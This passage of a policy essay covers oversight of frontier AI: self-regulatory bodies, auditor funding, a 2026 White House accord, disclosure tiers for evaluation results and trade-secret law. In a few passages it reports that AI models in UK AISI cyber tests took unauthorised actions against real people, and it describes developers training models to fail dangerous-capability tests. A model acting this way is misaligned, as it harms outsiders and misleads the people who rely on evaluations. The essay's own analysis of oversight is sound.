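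It would also let the industry governors reject anyone who seemed too strict. Five of the ten could block a candidate, and if they kept three independent seats vacant, industry would have a majority of ten to nine. The law could remove the incentive to block every candidate by letting the supervisor fill any seat that stays empty for more than 60 days.

Thomas expects a self-regulatory body to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop. He would therefore let the supervisor request a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. This combines two existing powers. The federal energy regulator can order the body that oversees electricity grid reliability to propose a standard, and the SEC can add to or delete from the rules of the bodies it supervises. To prevent abuse of this power, the supervisor would have to take public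 comment, give written reasons and face court review.

The threat works only if the supervisor could write a competent rule, so the government would still need its own experts. A self-regulatory body can only add to them. Thomas would build the supervisor from the part of CAISI that evaluates models before deployment and keep it in the Commerce Department, but separate from NIST.

For enforcement, Thomas proposes examiners separate from the staff who design the tests. They would audit models at every stage of their life, including models that a developer uses only internally. Most disputes would end in a settlement. A developer could appeal a formal decision to the board, then to the supervisor and then to a federal court. Thomas expects members to favour enforcement because each wants its rivals under scrutiny. That is plausible, but a handful of companies that meet regularly could also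 come to overlook each other's violations. As a safeguard, he would let the supervisor enforce the rules directly and punish the body if it neglects its duty.

The money would come from a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. If customers spent $300 billion a year on computing, a levy of 0.1% would raise $300 million. No single developer could threaten the budget by refusing to pay. The law would set upper and lower limits on the rate. Google both sells computing and develops models, so the levy would also have to cover computing that a company uses itself. Otherwise Google could avoid part of it by using its own data centres.

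Thomas admits that Congress could give a government regulator the same advantages, including industry funding and exemption from civil-service pay rules. He argues for a self-regulatory body on practical grounds, because Congress has repeatedly given these advantages to private bodies in fields including finance and energy, but never to an agency.

### Should the industry pay for its own standards?

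Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, Elham Tabassi, former chief AI adviser of NIST, and their co-author Kat Duffy accept that a body like FINRA could work, but they worry more than Thomas does about its funding. They compare it to credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a bond is to be repaid. The bank that issues the bond pays for the rating and can take its business to another agency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that later collapsed.

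They also doubt that a majority of public governors solves the problem. Over time, these governors may develop conflicts of interest of their own and lose sight of the public's priorities. Nguyen and colleagues call this "composition drift".

One proposal is to separate three tasks and fund them differently. Only funders outside the industry would pay for defining "safe" and "tested". Developers would pay for testing tools that every evaluator could use, which would make results comparable. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would do the evaluations. For example, the research institute RAND, with its experience in national security, could work with a group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, with its knowledge of civil rights.

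They would also tie funding to access by having each developer sign a single agreement, lasting several years, that covered both its payments and access to its models, including those it uses internally. The developer could then not quietly withdraw either one. This is a good safeguard for a voluntary system, where a developer might otherwise appear cooperative by continuing to pay while shutting evaluators out of its newest model. A law would be stronger, because even a long agreement expires, and a developer may refuse to renew it after a critical report.

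Under the strictest reading, Thomas's levy would not meet their objection, because AI companies would bear part of the cost. But a company couldn't choose to pay the levy to somebody else, as a rating agency's client can choose another agency. The Gujarat experiment also kept private auditors but changed who chose them, how they were paid and whether anyone checked their work. A compulsory levy at a rate fixed by law is therefore much less dangerous than a fee that the developer negotiates. Public money has its own risk, since a government can cut the budget of a body that offends it.

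Standards are the best place to follow Nguyen and colleagues' stricter rule, because writing them costs far less than testing models. A biased standard also affects every later evaluation that uses it, including those by honest evaluators, and repeat testing won't reveal the bias.

### How much independence is expertise worth?

A regulator can protect its independence by refusing to hire anyone from the industry, but it may miss what developers would rather hide. Suppose a team without industry experience notices half of all serious flaws and reports every one, while a team of former developers notices 90% but keeps quiet about a third of those. The experienced team still reports more of the flaws (0.9 × 2/3 = 60%), but this comparison is misleading if the ones it keeps quiet about are those that would delay an important release.

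Higher pay reduces this conflict by making testers less dependent on a future job. If the tester who earned $200,000 earned $700,000 instead, the expected cost of writing a harsh report would fall from $240,000 to 0.1 × 3 × $300,000 = $90,000, or less than two months' salary. Thomas suggests about $1 million a year as a benchmark for good AI engineers. That is far above most civil-service salaries, but paying 150 specialists that much would cost $150 million a year, less than the $200 million cost of a one-month hold in the earlier example.

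A waiting period before testers may join a developer helps too, but a long one will deter the people the regulator most wants to hire. Six months or a year on full pay would be easier to accept than a longer unpaid ban. Nguyen and colleagues want to make evaluation a profession, with stable careers and with scholarships in return for public service. They want people to stop seeing it as a step towards a job at a developer. This would take years to produce experienced staff, so it can't replace competitive salaries now.

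Thomas would also let developers lend staff to the committees that draft the rules. These employees would know the latest methods, but the rules would affect their permanent employer. They can safely explain how a test works and where it might fail, but they should not help set the pass mark or judge any model, whether their employer's or a competitor's.

Some safety staff would stay inside the companies. Under Thomas's plan, the officers who sign off on evaluations could need a licence from the self-regulatory body, and a committee of safety officers from all the developers could take warnings directly to its board. A licence would give an officer under pressure a reason to refuse, because signing a false report could end the officer's career, not just their current job. But the FAA's representatives at Boeing also had official authority, and many still felt pressure. The body should also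 protect officers against dismissal and give them a confidential way to report interference.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies on the companies to supervise themselves. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The Hindustan Times reported that Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign.

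The one-page document describes four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

| Layer | What the company should do | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking other systems | Company staff |
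| Internal review | Check that the controls work and that staff fix problems | Another company team |
| External assessment | Find out independently whether the controls work | An outside auditor or evaluator |
| Board oversight | Receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes problems | An independent committee of directors |

Banks and other large companies already use a similar structure, and it can catch honest mistakes. For example, a control team may overlook a badly isolated test environment that an internal reviewer or outside auditor would notice. The outside auditor also gives the board a source of information other than its own managers.

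But Trump called the accord only "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that the accord imposes no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. It doesn't specify who the auditors are or what they must test, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the results. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* describes developers' freedom to choose their preferred auditor, who needs no government licence, as an advantage. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would have the government license outside assessors.

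The Gujarat experiment suggests that this freedom is the accord's main weakness. Each developer chooses its auditor and presumably pays it, and nobody checks a sample of the audits. Gujarat's auditors hid most violations under the same conditions. AI evaluators may care more about their reputation than those auditors did, but readers can judge an evaluator's reputation only if they see its work. The directors on the board committee may have no job at the company, but their duty to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders limits their independence.

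The companies later met with the administration's AI task force, on 3 December, and promised to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They only "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, even if the auditor had not tested anything.

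The Cato Institute's article mentions that the FTC, which can punish companies for deceiving the public, might enforce the accord by acting against a developer that breaks a public promise. The FTC has already opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). It would have an easy case against a developer that announced an audit and hired nobody, but a much harder one if the developer hired a lenient auditor, because the accord sets no standard for a good audit.

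The accord may still lead to something stronger. It leaves room for later laws, and Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump has said he is considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. The government's task force must also report on the risks and opportunities of AI by the beginning of February, 120 days after its creation on 4 October (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*).

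The six companies could make the accord much more credible without waiting for a law. They could hire auditors for a fixed term of several years and give up the right to dismiss them over an unwelcome finding. They could also let CAISI draw the auditor from a list of qualified firms and have a second firm repeat some of the tests. A common fund to pay the auditors might need an exemption from competition law, which Thomas would include in his statute, but each company could accept the other conditions in its own contract. The public will not be able to tell a demanding audit from a lenient one unless the auditors can also publish at least some of their findings.

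## Which evaluation results should be published?

An auditor who is free to publish still has to decide what to leave out. One evaluation report can contain a warning that customers need, test questions that stop being useful once developers have read them, and instructions that a criminal could follow. Publishing the whole report would be dangerous, but if none of it were published, the public could not judge the developer or the regulator.

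### Methods, findings and performance

A regulator can be open about how it tests models and which results it treats as dangerous, about its findings on a particular company, and about its own performance, including its mistakes. Other public bodies choose different combinations. A tax office publishes its rules and yearly totals but keeps each taxpayer's file secret, while a food inspectorate may put a grade in every restaurant's window.

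If an AI-safety regulator hides its methods, developers can't prepare for its tests and nobody can check whether it treats them alike. If it hides its findings, customers may rely on a model that the regulator knows is unsafe. Other testers may also repeat its mistakes if it doesn't disclose them. The main reason for hiding a mistake is often to avoid embarrassment, so the regulator should allow the fewest exceptions to openness about its own performance.

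### Does publicity change what companies do?

The best evidence comes from OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator. In 2009 it began issuing press releases about workplaces that had broken safety rules. According to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, the policy required a release for any violation with a fine of at least $40,000, and OSHA sent the releases to local media and the trade press.

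Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) used this cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace with a $41,000 fine has probably behaved much like one with a $39,000 fine, but only the first would get a press release. If other workplaces near the first improve more than those near the second, publicity is the likely cause.

After a single OSHA press release about violations, compliance at other facilities rose by 73% and their workers had fewer injuries, according to JLC's *Study: OSHA Violation Press Releases Increase Compliance*. Johnson calculates that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to achieve the same improvement. His evidence suggests that employers wanted to avoid costly reactions from their workers, so the effect may depend on workers hearing the news and being able to respond. A summary by the American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling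 local newspapers might reduce the effect.

The figure of 210 doesn't carry over to an industry with about ten developers, and a comparison around a $40,000 cutoff can't show what happens after much larger violations. But the way publicity worked is still relevant. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and can change employers easily, so a developer may have more reason than a small factory to fear its own staff's reaction. Every developer would also hear about a finding against a rival, regardless of distance.

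Publishing findings could partly make up for a shortage of inspectors. In the earlier example of eight developers, two random inspections a quarter produced an expected fine of 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which was less than the gain of 1 from cutting corners. Suppose a developer also loses 1.5 units in staff and customers when a finding against it is published. Its expected loss is then 0.25 × (3 + 1.5) = 1.125, which exceeds the gain, so all eight comply.

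Publishing a mistaken finding is harder to undo than imposing a mistaken fine, because the regulator can repay a fine that a court overturns but can't make customers forget what they read. Unless the danger is urgent, the regulator should give the company a few days to point out factual errors before it publishes the finding, and should include the company's reply next to it.

### Secrecy that protects the public

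A regulator has reasons to keep some of its evidence confidential beyond the business interests that companies often cite. One is that developers can train a model for a test they have seen. In a test of dangerous abilities, the developer usually wants a low score, so it could train the model to refuse or fail the published questions while leaving the underlying ability intact. Publication can also distort a score by accident, because people copy test questions across the internet and developers collect that text for training. The model may then reproduce memorized answers it could not have worked out.

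A regulator can detect this by publishing some questions and keeping others secret. Suppose it has 200 equally hard questions and publishes 100 of them. A year later, a new model solves 60% of the secret questions but only 40% of the published ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, so the regulator should ignore the results on the published questions and ask the developer how it trained the model.

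Some findings would also help attackers. An exact description of a jailbreak lets anyone get past a model's safeguards until the developer fixes the weakness. After the fix, publication does more good than harm because other developers can check their own models for the same problem. A method for making a biological weapon, by contrast, remains dangerous after any software update.

Finally, publication may make companies less candid. A regulator can demand documents, but it often learns which ones to demand when an engineer mentions something that nearly went wrong. If anything an engineer says could be published, the company will have its lawyers speak to the regulator instead. The regulator could promise to keep voluntary conversations confidential, but that promise shouldn't cover facts it later confirms in its own tests. Otherwise, a company could keep any embarrassing fact secret by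 volunteering it first.

### What bank stress tests show

Bank regulators have debated these questions since the 2008 financial crisis. In a stress test, a regulator uses statistical models to estimate whether each large bank would have enough capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) to keep lending in a hypothetical severe recession. The regulator must decide whether to publish the banks' results and whether to publish the models that produced them.

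*Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) shows that publishing results can do harm. Suppose four banks own assets worth 130, 110, 90 and 70, and each must sell its assets for at least 100 to survive. If investors can't tell the banks apart, they will pay any of them the average of 100, and all four survive. If the regulator publishes the values, the two weaker banks fail. Economists call this lost chance to share risks the Hirshleifer effect.

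In a bad year, disclosing nothing can be worse than disclosing some or all of the results. If four banks' assets are worth 120, 100, 80 and 60, the average is 90, so no bank can raise enough to survive. Publishing every value would save the two strongest banks. But if the regulator reveals only that the weakest bank has failed the test, the average for the other three is 100, and all three survive. An earlier version of Goldstein and Leitner's paper likewise concludes that, in general, a regulator should disclose nothing in normal times and part of what it knows in bad times. The real problem is more complicated, partly because a strong bank may refuse to sell at the average price, and the best rule sometimes has several cutoffs.

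This argument for hiding results is weak in AI. Weaker banks survive because investors can't tell them from stronger ones, and investors still pay a fair price on average, but a dangerous model doesn't become safer when customers mistake it for a safe one. The useful lesson for an AI-safety regulator is that publishing a simple verdict can sometimes serve the public better than either silence or full detail.

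The research on secret methods is more relevant. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2017) finds that secrecy stops banks from gaming the test but can also deter investments that would benefit society. A bank that doesn't know how the regulator will judge a loan may decide not to make it. In the paper's model, secrecy is the wrong choice if the regulator can set the pass mark and is uncertain enough about the banks.

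An AI developer could face the same problem. Suppose it could add a feature worth $50 million that helps biologists design vaccines. It estimates a 20% chance that the feature would push its model over a secret danger threshold and cause a delay costing $300 million. The expected cost is 0.2 × $300 million = $60 million, which is more than the feature is worth, so the developer leaves it out, although it would probably have been allowed. If the threshold were public, the developer could test the feature against it first.

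The US Federal Reserve kept much of its method for stress-testing banks secret for years. Several business groups then sued it, arguing that this secrecy broke the law on how federal agencies make decisions. In 2024 the Federal Reserve promised to reveal its models, and in October 2025 its board voted six to one to seek public comment on them, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*. Michael Barr, the board's former head of supervision, voted against. Another governor, Stephen Miran, supported the plan because the stress test had never faced the scrutiny that public comment would bring, according to American Banker.

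The staff memo, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Federal Reserve, 2025), also recommended that the board publish the hypothetical recession for 2026 in advance and invite comment on how it designs such scenarios. In a formal notice in November 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed a permanent rule under which it would publish its models every year and take comments on changes.

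For the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve generally kept the previous year's models instead of applying the revised ones, according to its methodology document of February 2026. On 4 February 2026 it adopted final scenarios much like the proposed ones and voted to keep the banks' existing stress-test capital requirements until 2027. By then it could calculate new requirements with models that took the comments into account, according to its announcement.

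An AI-safety regulator could follow this order, publishing a new method and inviting criticism before using it to decide whether a company may release a model. But it should publish less than the Federal Reserve proposed to. A bank can exploit a published model only by changing what it lends or owns, whereas an AI developer can train its model on published test questions. The AI regulator should therefore publish the kinds of task, the scoring rule and the threshold, but keep the questions secret.

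### The classified threshold of June 2026

The American government chose much more secrecy in its June 2026 executive order, which made the test of models' hacking abilities classified. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop the test and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". According to the law firm Alston & Bird, they had to consult the director of NIST, but NIST does not share responsibility for the result.

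The government has good reason to classify the test questions, because a realistic hacking test may use unfixed software flaws, and publishing them would endanger everyone who uses the software. A secret threshold is harder to justify. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that classification may let the government widen or narrow its review without telling or consulting the public. Officials could raise the threshold a week before a favoured company's release, and its competitors would have no way of knowing.

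The government could plausibly object that a public threshold would let developers train their models to score just below it and let foreign governments learn what the NSA considers dangerous. It could largely address both concerns by describing the threshold in words and keeping the exact score secret. For example, it could define a covered model as one that usually breaks into an actively defended company network without human help. It could also announce the date and direction of every change to the secret score, and it should tell each developer its own result privately.

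Wiley's *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* points out that the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the order still creates a substantial system for reviewing models before release. If Congress made the reviews compulsory and kept the threshold classified, a developer couldn't tell from the law whether its next model had to be reviewed.

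### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

Companies can also decide what the public learns from an evaluation. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies have given it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

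Anthropic showed METR test scores for unreleased models, staff surveys and figures on computing power, and let it conduct about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, describes the access and results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, but the public received a shorter version.

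METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

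Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

His safety argument is strong for redacting the techniques behind the acceleration, but weaker for redacting its size, because a rival can't copy a number. Yet according to KSL, the redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

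METR's access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from a figure in the private version.

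The public sentence was close to the company's best estimate, but it left out how uncertain that estimate was and how close it was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but also thought that Anthropic might plausibly have crossed its early warning threshold by then. A regulator should therefore publish a range with its verdict, particularly when the result is near a threshold.

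METR's statement about redactions was useful because readers could compare it with earlier ones. At the beginning of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR reported that the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. A reader who compares that report with the November one can see that the November conclusions require much more trust in METR.

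Anthropic still decided what to remove. Apollo Research, another evaluator, works inside OpenAI on somewhat better terms, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

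A public regulator should decide what to redact from published evaluation results, subject to the law on trade secrets. The developer could propose redactions and give a reason for each, but the regulator should reject any whose only effect would be to make the developer look better.

### When the evaluator makes the mistake

An evaluator may also have to report its own failure. In July 2026, UK AISI discovered that models in its cybersecurity tests had taken unauthorised actions against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that this was the institute's standard practice at the time, and that one of Anthropic's models took such actions in nine of 43 test runs.

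UK AISI published an incident report on 4 August about a model's actions during cyber testing. It disclosed that the actions had caused no real-world harm, though some had had a limited effect outside the test. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that AISI also admitted it still didn't know when the model had understood that its actions were real. Such an admission is valuable because it shows other testers which questions are still open, and because a later correction won't look like a cover-up.

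The institute followed this on 23 October with *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), which examines why the model behaved as it did. By then the institute had improved the security, isolation and monitoring of its tests. Anthropic published its own analysis the same day. The two organisations had different reasons to be defensive, since the institute had designed the test and Anthropic had built the model. Because both accounts are public, readers can check them for disagreements.

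UK AISI's disclosure of the July incident is a good model for reporting mistakes quickly and investigating them thoroughly later. It is weaker evidence that UK AISI would disclose a failure nobody else could see, because the people affected might have told the press themselves and a model had left public messages online. A law should require evaluators to report every serious failure in their testing to an outside body, whether or not anyone else has noticed it.

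The duty should include failures to protect confidential data, because developers will hesitate to share secrets with a careless evaluator. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen an access key for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either incident.

A regulator should also publish how accurate its past verdicts were. A year after each release, it could compare what its testers predicted with what users and attackers found. If it cleared ten models and its tests missed dangerous abilities in three of them, developers and the public should know. This record would help the regulator argue for more staff or a longer testing period.

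### Sorting one report into tiers

Tiered disclosure means giving different audiences different amounts of detail about the same finding. Suppose a regulator tests an unreleased model on 40 simulated company networks. Without safeguards, the model breaks into 26 of them, or 65%. The regulator requires stronger protection for any model that would succeed more than half the time. During the test, its staff also find a jailbreak that gets past the developer's safeguards.

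The regulator could divide its report like this:

| Part of the report | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict: the model fails until the developer strengthens its safeguards | Public | Customers and other developers need to know it, and it contains no usable technique |
| Method: the kind of network, the model's tools and time, and the threshold | Public | Outside experts can criticise the test without seeing the questions |
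| Overall score: 26 of 40, with its margin of error | Public | Readers can see how clear the result was |
| Score for each type of attack | Regulator-only | It would show criminals which attacks the model does best |
| Test items: the 40 networks | Regulator-only, until the regulator stops using them | Developers could train their models for the test |
| The developer's training methods | Regulator-only | They may be trade secrets, and the public can understand the verdict without them |
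| Attack details: the jailbreak and any unknown software flaws | Classified, except that those who must fix a flaw receive the details they need | They would help someone cause serious harm |
| Redactions: what is missing, why, and whether the verdict depends on it | Public | Readers can see how much they have to take on trust |

With only 40 networks, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 80%. The lower end of that margin of error is almost exactly at the threshold, and publishing only a "fail" would hide that. A critic could reasonably ask for more tests, and the regulator would have to explain why it acted without them.

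Any of the regulator's staff working on a case can read a regulator-only document, but reading a classified one requires a security clearance that many good testers lack. Officials should therefore classify only details that could help someone do serious harm. Classifying the whole report would be simpler, but some of the people most likely to find a mistake would be unable to read it.

The regulator must choose the tiers before it knows the result. If it publishes good results at once and sometimes withholds bad ones, readers will assume that silence means failure, even when the cause is an administrative delay. A fixed publication date for every verdict avoids this. Models already in use need an exception, because attackers would learn from a public "fail" that there is a weakness to find. The regulator could delay publication by two weeks so the developer can fix the problem, but issue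 a warning sooner if attackers are already exploiting it.

### Who checks what the public cannot see?

A parliamentary committee has the democratic authority to read the secret parts of a report. It can question the regulator's head in private, compare the secret evidence with the public verdict, and change the law if the two don't match. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should want to see METR's full report on Anthropic and subpoena the company, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper.

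However, most members of parliament can't tell a good model evaluation from a bad one. They may also share the government's wish to protect a successful company, and they can't tell voters what they have read. The committee therefore needs its own technical staff and the right to publish a short statement on whether the evidence supports the verdict. It should include members of the opposition, who have a reason to look for mistakes.

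Outside experts with security clearance can check the technical work. METR did something similar, without a public mandate, when it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by one of Anthropic's models. According to METR's March 2026 review, Anthropic gave METR a version with five passages that were missing from the public version. An expert who has seen both versions can tell readers whether the missing passages would change their minds.

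Experts can discourage needless secrecy by checking a random sample of what the regulator withholds. Suppose a regulator withholds 60 passages in a year, and 12 of them have no good justification. If the experts pick ten at random, they have about a 91% chance of finding at least one of the 12. They could then examine the rest. The parliamentary committee should choose the experts, because a regulator that picks its own reviewers may avoid the critical ones. The ministry that grants clearances should have to explain any refusal to the committee.

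Delayed release lets the whole public check the results later. Each secret passage could become public automatically at a set time, such as when the regulator retires a test or a developer has fixed a flaw. An official who wanted to keep it secret for longer would have to ask the committee and give a reason. Without automatic release, a passage may stay secret only because nobody has time to review it.

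The public also needs to know that the report it eventually receives is the original. When the regulator finishes a report, it can publish a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the full text. The code reveals nothing useful about the contents, but changing one word would produce a different code. Years later, anyone can calculate the code again and confirm that nobody has altered the report. The regulator could do the same with its test questions and exact threshold before each test, to prove that it didn't change them after seeing the score.

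Delayed publication does not help people who have to decide now whether to trust a model, and some details, such as a working method for making a biological weapon, will never be safe to release. The committee and its experts should re-examine passages containing such details every few years and separate the dangerous instructions from any surrounding text that the public can safely read.

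## When should trade secrets give way?

Even if a passage would not help an attacker, a developer may object to the regulator publishing it because a competitor could copy what it describes. The law protects many such secrets, but not every fact that a company would prefer to keep private.

### What makes something a trade secret

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive and the American Defend Trade Secrets Act, both from 2016, define a trade secret in nearly the same way. The information must not be generally known to people who could use it, or easy for them to find out. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. Mondaq's *Trade secrets in the AI era* notes that a company doesn't have to register a trade secret, but that the information keeps its value only while it stays secret.

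A developer's recipe for training a model easily meets this definition. Even a failure can meet it. If a developer spends six months on a training method that doesn't work, a rival that learned of this could save that time. But a rival gains no useful knowledge from hearing that the developer skipped a test for biological-weapons risks. The developer might lose customers over the news, but only because they would learn something true about the product.

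Giving a trade secret to a regulator doesn't destroy it, because officials who must keep it confidential can't sell it or build a competing model with it, but publishing it does. The Directive leaves in place laws that require companies to give information to the authorities in the public interest, and laws that let public bodies release what they have received. A developer therefore can't refuse a lawful request from the AI Office by calling the answer a trade secret, though it can dispute how much the Office may pass on.

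### What the AI Office receives

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, the national authorities and everyone else who helps to apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need to assess risks and use their powers. They must protect it against hackers and delete it once they no longer need it.

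Critics think this article favours the companies. A contributor to Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that a company can claim secrecy with little evidence, and that the claim alone is often enough to block access. The Office had no enforcement powers at the time, so this was a prediction. The argument is more convincing for outside researchers and the public than for the Office. Article 78 has no procedure for testing whether a claimed secret is real, but a provider that refuses an information request from the Office risks a fine.

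The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to give the Office their full safety framework within five business days of confirming it. By the time they put a model on the market, they must also supply a Model Report, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. A company that the Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one without delay.

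These reports contain some of a developer's most valuable secrets. Besides the test results, a report must describe in general terms the techniques the developer plans to use to improve the model over the next six months. It should also cover discoveries that change the overall risk, such as a new design that needs much less computing power.

The developer must include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder to show only reassuring ones. But if a model does something dangerous in one run out of ten, five random examples will all look harmless 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The Office can ask for more examples, and with 30 that figure falls to about 4%.

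Signatories must also report serious incidents, with an analysis of the causes. The deadline is 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories may redact these reports only where other EU law requires it. The code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less afraid to report.

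The public gets much less. Signatories promise to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports "as necessary", and the developer is the first to judge what is necessary. Anyone who wants more has to ask the Commission for the documents.

### The right to see EU documents

Regulation 1049/2001 gives people and organisations in the EU a right of access to documents held by the EU institutions, including documents that companies have sent them. Under Article 4(2), an institution must refuse access if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The same article protects inspections, investigations and audits. "Commercial interests" is broader than "trade secrets", so a developer could try to use the exception to block the release of an embarrassing test result that no rival could copy.

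Two medicines companies tested the exception in cases that ended in January 2020. PTC Therapeutics had given the European Medicines Agency (EMA) a clinical study report on Translarna, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease. MSD Animal Health Innovation and its affiliate Intervet had submitted toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine. After authorising both products, the agency decided to release the reports, with some passages redacted, to outsiders who had requested them. The companies wanted the courts to presume that the reports were confidential as a whole.

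They lost. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020) summarises both judgments. An institution may rely on a general presumption of confidentiality for certain kinds of document, but it can always examine a document passage by passage instead. Before the agency decides, a company that objects must identify the passages and explain the nature, purpose and scope of the data, so that a court can understand how disclosure would foreseeably harm the company. PTC had not given the agency such an explanation, and witness statements that companies produced after the decision came too late. MSD had not identified the harmful passages to the General Court, the lower EU court, either.

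This standard requires a company to explain the harm in detail, but the harm doesn't have to be large. The IPKat's *The right of the public to access documents* (2020) notes that a company needn't show that the damage would be "serious". The outcome was less certain than it looks now. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Hogan, had recommended the opposite result, as Bore (2020) explains in *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents*.

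### The glyphosate studies

The General Court went further in 2019, in two cases about the weedkiller glyphosate. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. Eight months later the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in humans. The two agencies differed partly because EFSA had used unpublished industry studies, which the cancer agency had not been able to assess.

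Four members of the European Parliament asked for these studies. EFSA released the raw data and the findings of 75 of them but withheld the methods and the discussion of the results. It argued that the owners had invested heavily in the studies, and that scientists could check its work with what it had already published. The four went to court over the 12 studies they considered most important.

The EU General Court decided *Hautala and Others v EFSA* (2019) without weighing these arguments against each other. Under another regulation, on environmental information, an overriding public interest exists automatically if the information "relates to emissions into the environment". Farmers spray glyphosate on fields, so studies of its effects on people fell under this rule, and no evidence of commercial harm could have justified EFSA's refusal to disclose them. The judges reasoned that the public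 must be able to check whether the authority assessed the emissions correctly.

EFSA also objected that laboratories had given rats and mice far higher doses than people would ever encounter. The court replied that the purpose of a study matters more than its conditions. The rule covers tests of a substance under the worst realistic conditions, but not tests of uses that nobody could foresee.

The second case concerned two toxicity studies that were central to setting the amount of glyphosate a person can safely consume each day (Burchi, 2019, *European Court Annuls Prior Judgments to Protect Testing Information*). Anthony Tweedale, a Brussels resident, requested the studies in 2014. Sweden supported him (EU General Court, 2019, *Case T‑716/14*), and he won for the same reason that decided the first case.

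### Do these rulings reach model evaluations?

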